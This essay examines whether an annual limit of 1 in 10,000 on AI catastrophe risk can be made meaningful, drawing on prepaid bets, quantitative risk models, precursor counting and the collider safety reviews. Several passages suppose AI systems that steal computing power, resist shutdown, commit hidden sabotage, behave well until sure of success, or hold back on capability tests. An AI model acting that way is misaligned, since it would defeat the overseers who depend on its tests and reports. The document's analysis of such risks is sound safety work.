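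Nobody would be left to collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, though lesser catastrophes that also break the limit would leave survivors who could settle the bet. The usual solution is to pay the pessimist in advance. *Betting on bad futures* describes a version that the economist Garett Jones proposed in 2012, in which the person who expects the end of the world gets the money now and pays it back with extra if the world is still there.

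The best-known example is a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky. Caplan (2017) explains that he paid Yudkowsky $100 in January of that year. If AI outside human control has not ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. If it has, Yudkowsky will have had the use of the money without repaying it.

People can bet money on extinction, but this bet reveals little about what either man believes. Suppose both could borrow or lend at 2% a year above inflation. Over 13 years, $100 would grow to about $129, so owing $200 is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if he thinks the world has at least a 35% chance of ending. Caplan profits on average if he thinks the chance is any lower, so we can't tell from his willingness to bet whether he would put it at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10. At an interest rate of 5.5%, Yudkowsky would break even without believing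 in any danger, and Caplan called it mainly a bet that rates would stay below that level.

In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner called it "really just a loan" apart from the publicity. Yudkowsky explained there that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and that he had wanted, half in jest, to use Caplan's winning streak to help the world survive. He added that the bet was not necessarily a strong statement of his beliefs.

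Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a second, more informative wager, in which he paid Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. With less than four years to run and the same 2% interest rate, these terms suit a borrower only if he puts the chance of the world ending by then at about 46% or more. Colbourn does seem to be that worried. In a similar bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he puts the chance of doom at about 90% if AI reaches human-level generality. His opponent in that bet put the yearly risk of extinction at 1 in 10 million, a thousandth of the limit discussed here.

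Prepaid bets can reveal credences of that size, but they are far too imprecise for a limit of 1 in 10,000. A lender who puts the risk at exactly 1 in 10,000 and advances $10,000 for a year should ask for $10,001 back, on top of normal interest. A lender who thinks the risk is ten times the limit should ask for $10,010. Ordinary doubts about whether the borrower will remember the debt or be able to pay it would obscure that nine-dollar difference.

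The terms of a bet would also have to match the harm. In the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth, so Yudkowsky would owe $200 even if AI had killed 800 million people, or several billion.

### Three readings of the same limit

The statement "the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity is below 1 in 10,000 a year" can be a claim about a frequency, a claim about a credence, or a report of the result of a prescribed procedure.

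| Reading | What would make it true | What evidence bears on it | Who could be found in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Over a very long run of comparable years, AI causes a catastrophe in fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Catastrophes and clean years | In practice nobody, unless a catastrophe happens |
| Credence | A named person or panel, having weighed the evidence, believes the chance is below 1 in 10,000 | Tests and arguments that ought to change the belief; the holder's bets, other forecasts and consistency | Anyone who reports a belief they do not hold; a company that goes ahead although its named panel puts the risk above the limit |
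| Output of a prescribed procedure | The required method, correctly followed, gives a figure below 1 in 10,000 | Records of each step; a second team's result | A company that skips or alters a step, or goes ahead with a figure above the limit |

The frequency reading has a clear meaning. A world with an AI catastrophe every century is very different from one with none in 10,000 years. But the critics are right about it in practice, because nobody could tell which world they were in soon enough to act. It is also unclear which years would count as comparable, since AI changes so much from one year to the next.

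Critics have a weaker case against the credence reading. Cosmos Institute argues that if a belief need only be consistent with the holder's other beliefs, it cannot be wrong about the world and so carries no information about it. But a reasonable credence also has to respond to evidence, and researchers can test some of its inputs. For example, the analyst who started at 1 in 1,000 moved to 1 in 5,000 after every leading model passed a test for hidden sabotage. That step relied on a guess that the models had only a 16% chance of passing if a catastrophe was coming. If researchers then trained some models to commit sabotage and 60% of those passed, the analyst might raise the 16% to 60%. The same clean result would then lower the estimate only to about 1 in 1,300, more than seven times the limit.

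Such experiments do much less to settle the starting opinion, so the rule has to name whose probability estimate counts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a November 2026 study, cites a survey in which AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI anywhere from 0% to 100%. The median answer from 241 language models asked the same question was 10%, and 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agree far more closely than the researchers, but this is weak evidence that they are right because they learned from much of the same text.

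Some philosophers doubt that there is any credence to report. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, describes a "tuxedo syndrome" in which risk analysts treat a new technology like a roulette wheel, with odds that can be calculated. Hansson thinks a new technology is more like an unexplored jungle, where not all the dangers are known. Shafer notes that Andrei Kolmogorov, who laid the modern foundations of probability theory, also held that some events have no probability.

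A regulator still has to decide whether a company may release its model, and approving the release means treating the risk as low enough. Writing the number down at least lets others challenge it. Hansson's warning applies most strongly when readers can't tell how the number was produced, and Hansson asks analysts to clearly separate experts' estimates from observed frequencies.

If the number is the output of a prescribed procedure, the charge of emptiness fails, because inspectors can check whether a company followed the steps and what figure came out without waiting for a catastrophe. But a rule that is easy to verify can still be useless. If a procedure gave 1 in 50,000 for every model, every company would comply and nobody would be safer. The output matters only if a well-informed person would be justified in adopting it as a credence.

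Researchers can test whether the procedure measures danger by running it on a model they have deliberately made dangerous. If the figure hardly rises, the procedure is not measuring danger, and passing it shows only that a company can complete the paperwork.

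## Building an estimate from parts that can be checked

Although there are no past AI catastrophes to count, people can measure many of the things that would have to happen before one. Hackers attack companies every day, testers record which tasks an AI model can complete, and surveys measure what crime costs. A risk model combines such parts into a risk estimate. The estimate is still a credence, but outsiders can check some of its parts and could find errors in the model long before a catastrophe.

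### Six steps from a scenario to a figure

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step method. They tested it on AI-assisted hacking and believe it would also work for biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

Analysts first choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Standard lists of these gave 560 combinations, and the team kept a small number that were plausible given history or common sense.

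They then describe each scenario with four quantities: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. They split the chance of success into the stages an attacker has to complete. If each stage's probability assumes that the earlier stages worked, the chance of completing all k stages is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

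An attacker with several independent routes needs only one to work. If two routes succeed 10% and 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%.

Next, the analysts estimate these quantities for a world without AI, using past attack rates, incident reports and case studies. To see whether expert review would catch mistakes, the team secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test was small, with only one reviewer and three changes.

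The fourth step is to find a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, that indicates how much an AI model could help at each stage. In the fifth, experts translate benchmark results into probabilities. For example, they estimate how likely a crime group would be to develop a certain piece of malware if a given task were the hardest its AI could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discusses the answers with the others and revises them. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and the relevant danger well.

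Murray and colleagues therefore also tried having language models play five cybersecurity experts. When the models worked from two hacking benchmarks, their estimates of AI's effect differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the estimates were consistent but doesn't establish that they were accurate. On trends and reasoning, the models agreed closely with only one of two groups of human experts.

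Finally, a computer draws a value for every quantity from the experts' ranges, combines the values, and repeats this many times. Analysts can use the resulting spread of possible results to make claims such as "a 10% chance of more than $5 billion in damage a year".

The experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the average result, so the method probably understates total harm when a few extreme events cause most of it. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those events separately. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year applies to total risk, but Murray and colleagues do not add their scenarios up into a total. Each scenario needed so much detail to be credible that they had to cover fewer of them.

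### What the authors measured and what they supplied

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used this approach in July to translate companies' differently worded thresholds into a common unit. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attacks a year, P is the chance that one succeeds, and h is the harm done by each success. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI. They assume that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add 20% to that number, that 12% of the added attempts would succeed, and that each success would cost $10,000. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion a year. Adding up ten types of attack gives $67.9 billion.

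Few of the inputs are measurements:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of cybercrime without AI | $500 billion (90% range: $100 billion to $1 trillion) | Other researchers' estimate from victim surveys and security spending |
| How often the model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 6 times in 10 | Tests |
| How the $500 billion divides among ten types of attack | For example, $80 billion for phishing | The authors, who chose values that add up to the total |
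| Extra attacks that AI makes possible | 2% to 20%, depending on type | The authors |
| Success rate of AI-assisted phishing, fraud and small-business ransomware | 12% to 30% | The authors |
| Share of the harm that remains if only vetted customers have access | 0.1% to 9%, depending on the attacker's skill | The authors |

The tested success rate affects only two of the ten types of attack, which contribute $18 billion of the $67.9 billion. Nearly three quarters of the total comes from high-volume crimes for which Anterola and colleagues supplied every value except the overall cost. They acknowledge this and warn against using the values for release decisions without independent validation.

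They also point out a conflict inside their own model. The tests suggest that an AI-assisted attack on a large company's network succeeds 60% of the time, but multiplying expert-based probabilities for each stage gives 8.4%, about a seventh of that. They use the 60%. With the lower figure, the $18 billion would shrink to about $2.5 billion. The lower figure is also far below the 50% that they assign to this kind of attack without AI, so at least one of the three numbers must be badly off. There is far better data on hacking than on any route to mass death, so estimates for rarer harms could easily disagree by more.

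The paper compares its estimates of annual harm with $1 billion, the figure California's law applies to a single incident. The estimate for public access exceeds $1 billion even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. Restricting access to vetted customers lowers the estimate to $0.32 billion, but that result is less certain because it depends on guesses about how well vetting works. The paper treats those guesses as targets for an auditor to test. On its central figures, a company would have to show that its controls cut the harm to about 1.5% of what public access would allow.

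### Why biology got no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same formula on biological weapons and stopped before reaching a figure. Researchers can use breach reports to correct a mistaken estimate for hacking, but sophisticated biological attacks have almost no modern record. N is therefore close to zero, nobody has observed P for a complete attack, and h is a hypothetical death toll.

Nor did they find a test that could stand in for the missing record. They cite a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND in which teams planned attacks with and without a language model. The plans made with the model were not significantly more viable. In later trials by Anthropic, people using two successive models scored 1.82 and 1.97 times as high on laboratory protocols as people without them, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged the next model slightly less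 helpful. These were small trials reported without margins of error, and a model that recognises a test may hold back. The paper therefore specifies what a biological threshold would need, which is mainly expert estimates for the stages that depend on materials and hands-on skill, and leaves the number blank. (Forecasters have put numbers on biological risk anyway, which makes their track record important.)

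An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive such a calculation would be to the chance assigned to each stage. Suppose five groups a year try to kill a tenth of humanity, and each must get through six stages with a 10% chance at each. The yearly chance of success is 5 in a million, a twentieth of the 1 in 10,000 limit. If AI raised four of the six chances to 50%, the yearly chance would be about 1 in 320, or 31 times the limit. That is more than a 600-fold increase, even though no single stage would have become easy. Panel members who disagreed about whether the chance at each stage was 10% or 50% could therefore disagree about whether the same company met the limit.

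When the probabilities of the stages are multiplied, a tenfold gain at an easy stage raises the product as much as a tenfold gain at a hard one. But an easy stage has little room to improve, since a 50% chance can at most double. This partly supports the common reassurance that AI helps mostly with information while physical work remains the bottleneck. The reassurance is weaker if attackers have several ways through a hard stage, because a single low probability then understates their chances. Anterola and colleagues add that automated laboratories and biological design software are already lowering the physical barriers.

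For AI that speeds up AI research, they did not attempt the formula, because such a speedup has never happened before. They propose a trigger of progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They calculate that Mythos Preview represented a pace of about 2.7 times the trend. Across their three cases, the closer a danger came to a worldwide catastrophe, the less of the formula they could fill in.

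### How a model of an unseen event can fail

A risk model for a catastrophe also predicts smaller harms, and those predictions can prove false within a year or two. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts AI will increase damage from cyberattacks tenfold. If yearly damage estimates made with a consistent method show no such rise, that is strong evidence against the model, and the analysts should review its values and structure. A forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

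Bayes' rule determines how much the failed prediction should lower confidence in the model. Suppose an analyst thinks the rise would show up in the statistics 90% of the time if the model is right, and 5% of the time if AI has changed little. Flat statistics are then 9.5 times as likely if AI has changed little (95%) as they are if the model is right (10%). An analyst who was 75% confident in the model should now be about 24% confident.

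To be checkable, though, the forecast has to be larger than the error in the measurements. The $67.9 billion in Anterola and colleagues' calculation would be a 14% rise on a total that researchers know only to within a factor of ten. A new estimate of the total could not reveal a rise that small, although repeating the same victim survey every year might.

Causes are also hard to separate. AI models, criminals' use of them and companies' defences all change at the same time, so a flat trend could mean that AI did not help attackers or that it helped defenders just as much. Murray and colleagues therefore want to publish predictions before controlled experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out hacking tasks. They also mention that security firms could check a forecast from one of their models, which predicts a substantial increase in ransomware attacks per criminal group once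 AI systems master BountyBench, a benchmark built on real software flaws.

A failed forecast of a small harm is evidence against the parts of the model that the small harm and the catastrophe share, such as how much AI helps at each stage of an attack. A successful forecast is less reassuring, because a model could predict ransomware perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000 about how often an attack escalates to 800 million deaths. To learn how often that happens, regulators need to watch for events between the small harm and the catastrophe.

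### Counting precursors

A precursor is a lesser event that would normally come before the catastrophe. The February 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* describes one candidate, an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing power on its own.

Suppose a company and its regulator agree that 1 in 100 such precursors would lead to an AI catastrophe, and that every catastrophe would follow one. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then the yearly rate of precursors divided by 100. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year therefore allows an average of one precursor a century.

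Now suppose two happen in five years. At a rate of one a century, the expected number in five years is 0.05. If precursors occur independently, the chance of at least two is

1 − e^(−0.05) × (1 + 0.05) ≈ 0.0012

or about 1 in 800. That is possible, but it is a poor explanation. Two events in five years are about 230 times more probable if the true rate is two every five years. A decade without a catastrophe, by comparison, is almost no evidence about the limit.

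Five years without a precursor would also be evidence, favouring a rate of one precursor per century over a rate of two every five years by 7 to 1.

After the two events, the company can accept that the limit has been broken or say that precursors are less dangerous than everyone had thought. If precursors happen 0.4 times a year, the limit holds only if the chance that one leads to catastrophe is at most 0.0001/0.4, or 1 in 4,000. The company would have to cut its agreed figure of 1 in 100 by a factor of 40.

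Splitting the risk in two makes the rate of precursors measurable, but the chance that a precursor leads to a catastrophe still depends on judgement. The company could point out that neither event led to a catastrophe, but there would be a 98% chance of that even if the true figure were 1 in 100, so it favours the new figure by only 1.02 to 1. By the rule of three, excluding anything above 1 in 4,000 would take about 12,000 precursors without a catastrophe. At 0.4 precursors a year, that is 30,000 years, as long as it would take to confirm the original limit by counting catastrophes.

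Investigators can still find evidence about that second half by asking what stopped each event. If a cloud provider noticed the theft within an hour and shut the system down, and would have done so in almost any version of events, a lower figure is reasonable. If the system failed only because of a careless mistake, 1 in 100 may have been too low. Investigators can also split the remaining step again, for example into a 1 in 10 chance that the system resists shutdown for a week and a 1 in 10 chance that this leads to catastrophe. About 30 events in which no system resisted would put the resistance figure below 1 in 10, and even one in which a system did resist would be very informative.

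The agreement that every catastrophe passes through the precursor matters just as much. If half the risk comes from catastrophes that happen without the precursor, the limit allows only one precursor every 200 years. An AI system that behaved well until it was sure of success might produce no precursors at all, and its record would look like that of a safe system.

### Rival theories that fit the same history

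The February essay argues that this problem goes deeper than missing data. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific theories give roughly the same value in light of the evidence. The chance that a large asteroid hits Earth is canonical because astronomers who began with different estimates would converge as they tracked its orbit, even though nobody has seen that particular collision. The essay considers the chance of an AI catastrophe non-canonical because theories that predict disaster and theories that predict safety make the same predictions about everything that has happened so far. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore close to 1, so the evidence barely changes anyone's initial odds.

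In the essay, both sides have unlimited computing power and perfect reasoning, so their disagreement comes from their starting odds, or priors, rather than from human error. In a standard approach from information theory, each extra binary digit needed to write down a theory halves its prior. But length depends on the language, so a theory of deceptive AI may be short in the concepts of one school and long in those of another.

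Suppose one theory puts the yearly risk at 1 in 10 and its rival puts it at 1 in 100,000. In one school's language the dangerous theory is ten binary digits shorter than its rival, and in the other's it is ten digits longer. The first school therefore gives odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the dangerous theory and estimates the yearly risk at about 1 in 10. The second gives odds of 1,024 to 1 against it and estimates the risk at about 1 in 9,300. Even the second school's estimate is slightly above the limit, although it considers the dangerous theory about a thousand times less likely than the safe one.

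New evidence can also widen the disagreement between the schools. The author imagines an AI model that finds many unknown software flaws. People who expect AI to escape control conclude that abilities are growing faster than safeguards and raise their estimate, while others expect the warning to prompt regulators to act and lower theirs. If enough evidence has this effect, gathering more may not bring agreement.

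The essay also objects to vaguely defined disasters such as the "permanent loss of humanity's potential". No one can tell from a finite stretch of history whether a loss is permanent, so any practical test for it will misclassify some futures. A limit defined by the deaths of a tenth of humanity mostly avoids this problem, because survivors could count the dead.

One reader replied with the example of a planet that had never been hit by a meteor. If its inhabitants saw a Moon-sized one heading for them, they could estimate their chance of extinction from physics and geology. The reader argued that AI is similar, since everyday facts about algorithms, economics and politics provide plenty of evidence about how it will turn out. The author agreed about the meteor but answered that the planet's inhabitants already know the mechanism, because they have watched gravity act on other objects. People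 who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself, and facts that every theory predicts equally well cannot help them choose between theories.

It is true that only evidence that separates the theories counts, but the claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the starting odds unchanged is too strong. Suppose one theory puts the risk at 1 in 100 every year and another at 1 in 10,000. A thousand years without a catastrophe would favour the second theory by about 21,000 to 1. The claim does hold for theories that place all the danger in the future, for instance after AI becomes able to overpower humanity, and these are among the most worrying theories. But people who hold them usually also make claims about the present that researchers can test, such as that training changes how a model behaves without changing its goals.

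### Which links have evidence that separates the theories

Whether the number is canonical therefore depends on the link. Cosmos Institute similarly distinguishes what it calls proximate estimates, such as how often current safety techniques fail, from the ultimate estimate of extinction. It accepts that people can investigate the proximate estimates but objects to combining them into a single percentage.

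| Link in the model | Evidence available | Does it separate rival theories? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model is able to do the dangerous task | Benchmarks and simulated attacks | Yes, unless the model hides what it can do |
| Someone tries to misuse it | Crime reports for hacking; very few cases for mass killing | Yes for crime, barely for mass killing |
| A model pursues harmful goals of its own | Tests for deception and sabotage | Partly, since a well-behaved model and a careful deceiver can give the same result |
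| Safeguards fail | Attempts by testers to get past them; audits of access controls | Yes, but companies publish little of it |
| The attempt works | Simulated networks and trials with volunteers | Partly for hacking, weakly for biology |
| The harm grows until a tenth of humanity is dead | None from AI; pandemics and wars are loose guides | Hardly at all |

Evidence is strongest near the start of the chain and weakest at the end. Two analysts could agree on every earlier link and still reach totals a thousandfold apart if one gives the last link a 1 in 10 chance and the other 1 in 10,000. A risk model can show where they disagree, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

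A company may be able to comply without taking a position on the last link, the chance that a successful attempt would kill a tenth of humanity. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if the earlier links multiply to 1 in 20,000 a year, the limit holds even if every successful attempt would kill that many people. The strongest argument of this kind would be that the company's AI cannot do the dangerous task at all, which is close to how capability thresholds already work. As models become more capable, that argument weakens, and the company has to rely on its safeguards and its models' goals.

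The chain also depends on tests showing what the models can do. Murray and colleagues warn that if models underperform in tests, because testers tried too little or the models held back, the estimate will understate the risk in every scenario. They expect this uncertainty to matter more than any other value in the model. It is part of the larger chance that the whole safety argument is wrong, which no single link in the chain accounts for.

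### Scenarios nobody has listed

All the calculations so far concern scenarios that somebody thought of. The mathematics that Murray and colleagues use normally includes a "leak" term for routes to harm missing from the model. They set it to zero to keep their first version simple, but acknowledged that they had not covered every route.

Counting unlisted scenarios as zero is a large assumption when the limit applies to total risk. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and a company's listed scenarios add up to 1 in 50,000, the company complies only if its list captures at least a fifth of the real risk. The calculation doesn't show that it does, and Murray and colleagues concede that their way of choosing scenarios favours familiar kinds of attack. They think this is acceptable when looking 12 months ahead.

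In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to make the list longer. They divide catastrophic events into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those nobody has thought of. Writers would produce detailed stories of possible AI disasters, and insurance underwriters, working separately, would estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. An agency would publish the results and commission the next story. They model the idea on a US terrorism insurance programme. Although no radioactive car bombing had ever taken place, the programme once asked insurers to estimate their losses from one in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the hour and the wind direction.

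Their formula for what an analyst misses without this exercise is simple. Let λ be how often an imagined event would happen in a year, ξ its average cost, and π the chance that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. On average the analyst's estimate is wrong by

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

An event that happens once in 1,000 years and costs $2 trillion has an expected loss of $2 billion a year. An analyst with a 25% chance of thinking of it would understate that loss by $1.5 billion a year on average. Carpenter and colleagues find that the exercise helps most in its early rounds if other analysts are getting better at imagining disasters on their own.

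This result depends on the favourable assumption that the underwriters' figures are right on average, and allowing for random errors only makes them less precise. But underwriters never see the imagined disaster happen, so nothing would reveal a shared bias, and alarmed underwriters could overstate a risk as easily as complacent ones could miss it. The chance of the exact attack in a detailed story, with that bomb on that corner at that hour, is also almost zero. A regulator needs a figure for all the attacks the story represents, so somebody has to judge how many that is.

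The formula also compares only analysts who speculate with analysts who do not. It leaves out events that nobody has imagined, because both groups miss them, but those events still count toward a limit on the total risk. Carpenter and colleagues note that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident that they have missed little, while someone who never tried might assume the unknown part is large.

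A regulator can judge roughly how much risk is still unlisted from how much each round adds. Suppose three rounds in a row find new scenarios with probabilities of 1 in 20,000, 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 40,000 a year. Together they exceed the limit, and the slow decline suggests that a fourth round would find more. If ten rounds by independent teams add almost nothing, the list probably includes nearly everything those teams can imagine. A more inventive AI system could still find a route they missed.

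## Allowing for the chance that the safety argument is wrong

A risk model can cover every route to catastrophe that anyone has imagined and still contain a false theory, a bad input or an arithmetic error. Its risk estimate is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. When the limit is as low as 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance that the argument is unsound can matter more than the estimate itself.

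### Adding the doubt to the estimate

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The total risk is the risk if the safety argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if it is unsound times the chance that it is unsound. A company's report gives only the risk if the argument is sound.

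Suppose a company's model puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million a year, a hundredth of the limit. An auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is unsound, and that the yearly risk would be 5% in that case. The total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005

That is 5 in 10,000, or five times the limit. The company's own figure accounts for only about 0.2% of this total, so refining the model until it gave 1 in a billion would barely lower the total. To comply, the company would have to cut the chance that its model is unsound to about 0.2%, or show that the yearly risk would be under 1% even if the model were unsound.

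Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher, so a flawed argument is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it. In their main example, allowing for a flaw raises a report's estimate from 1 in a billion to about 1 in a million. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should take such reports at face value, the figure would be about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

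### How often careful arguments fail

To estimate how common flawed arguments are, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions. Journals had withdrawn about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in the biomedical database MEDLINE. Researchers estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals were checked as closely as those that receive the most scrutiny. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum rate of serious errors, because many errors never lead to a retraction. They also looked at hospitals, where staff get a drug dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases even though lives depend on it. From this they judged it reasonable to assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation.

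Errors can also come from the theory or the model. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory of heat that left out radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction of lithium-7 out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

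These rates do not apply directly to AI. A retracted paper has not necessarily understated a danger, and a small error would not matter to a company whose estimate is a hundred times below the limit. But most AI risk models rely on judgement for many of their inputs, and even in hacking, where data are plentiful, two methods of estimating the same success rate gave results that differed sevenfold. Assuming only a 1% chance of a serious error therefore seems generous to the company.

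### What happened with the particle colliders

Ord and colleagues were responding to safety reviews of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. One fear was that collisions could create a "strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that might convert the Earth into more of itself. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a physicist seems to have started the strangelet scare while trying to calm fears about black holes.

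Two teams reviewed RHIC in 1999, and both looked for natural versions of the experiment. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, pointed to the Moon, where cosmic rays have caused about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei over five billion years without destroying it. The strength of this evidence depends on which lunar collisions resemble the ones at RHIC, where gold would hit gold:

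| Lunar collisions that count | Highest chance of catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year life |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 2 in 100 billion |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful bound |

Jaffe and colleagues favoured the top row because they thought strangelets were more likely to form at lower energies. Every row also depends on how fast strangelets would move. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest, whereas one made on the Moon by a cosmic ray would probably move fast enough to break up in the soil. If strangelets emerged only at rest relative to the collision, the Moon's survival would be no evidence that RHIC is safe.

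*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) avoided that problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and make them explode, so astronomers would see more supernovae than they do. This bounded the risk at about 2 in 100 million over RHIC's life. But this bound also fails if strangelets last long enough to do harm at RHIC but decay long before a star forms around them. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". They relied instead on theory, which suggested that strangelets were probably unstable, almost certainly had a harmless electric charge, and were very hard to make.

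In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent objected to how both teams had described their bounds. He multiplied the bounds by the world's six billion people and found that the supernova bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest of the Moon bounds allowed 60,000. Nobody would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Dar and colleagues had also concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, although their bound was consistent with a high probability that the collider would destroy the Earth in that time.

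The Moon team first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the phrase after Kent's criticism. Kent later guessed at the source of the confusion. If a catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be e^(−10,000), or practically zero. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and its chance of surviving would be 37%. The Moon's survival is therefore weak evidence against a risk of that size.

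Kent stressed that these were upper bounds and that the true risk could well be zero. He objected to the procedure, because physicists had decided what risk was acceptable after seeing their own results. Kent wanted society to agree on limits well before any such experiment, with experts who had no stake in it taking part.

Ord and colleagues added that the supernova argument took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far higher than the bound of 2 in 100 million. They also noted that RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the safety review had ignored the bias in what survivors can observe. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected bound on accelerator disasters was 1 in a trillion a year. Kent replied, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*,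 that their method contained "a fundamental error" and that the new figure still depended on the Moon team's more favourable assumptions. In an extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent and others for spotting loopholes.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), the later review of the LHC, was more careful. It dealt directly with the difference in speed between natural and artificial collisions. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast-moving, uncharged black holes, which would then have destroyed these stars long ago. It also used RHIC's results to check the Moon argument. Collisions between copper nuclei, which are similar to iron nuclei, followed the same pattern as collisions between gold nuclei, and the particles' speeds were spread at least as widely as the 1999 review had assumed.

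Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat" and gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, put the odds below 1 in 10^40 in a talk. No human argument can support such a number. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance that the physics was wrong, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster in that case, the total would be 1 in 10^18, which is 10^22 times higher than Mangano's figure.

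### The guess in the formula

The weak point of the formula is the risk under an unsound argument, which is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues admit that for the LHC "we really have very little idea" what it should be. Critics can fairly say that the 5% in the AI example decides the answer and that the auditor made it up. The next table gives the total for other guesses, as a multiple of the limit, when the company's model says 1 in a million:

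| Chance the model is unsound | Yearly risk if unsound: 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | Just over 1 |
| 0.1% | Just over 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The company's figure of 1 in a million has almost no effect on any of these totals. A regulator can use the table to see what the company has to defend, but not to determine which column is right. If there is a 1% chance that its model is unsound, the company must argue that AI would pose a yearly risk below 1% even without the protections the model describes.

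It is harder to argue for AI than for colliders that the risk would be small even if the safety argument were wrong. A flaw in a safety argument adds no danger and only returns people to what they would have believed without the argument. Jaffe and colleagues noted that the assumptions that defeat the Moon and supernova bounds would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely, and most physicists thought the danger remote even without those bounds. With AI, informed people disagree about the danger from the start, so a company and its critics could agree that its risk model has a 1% chance of being unsound and still differ a hundredfold on the total risk.

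### A bound that does not need the guess

Nuclear engineers had the same problem in the early 1990s with the British reactor Sizewell B. Its software had to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, and experts could not agree whether the evidence showed this. Regulators eventually accepted a claim of 1 in 1,000, partly because they could rely more on a simpler backup system. At one stage people seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain.

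Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out when that reasoning is valid. Suppose an expert claims that the chance of failure is at most y, and has a doubt x that the claim is true. In the worst case the chance of failure is exactly y if the claim is true, and failure is certain if it is false. The expert's overall probability of failure is then at most

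(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

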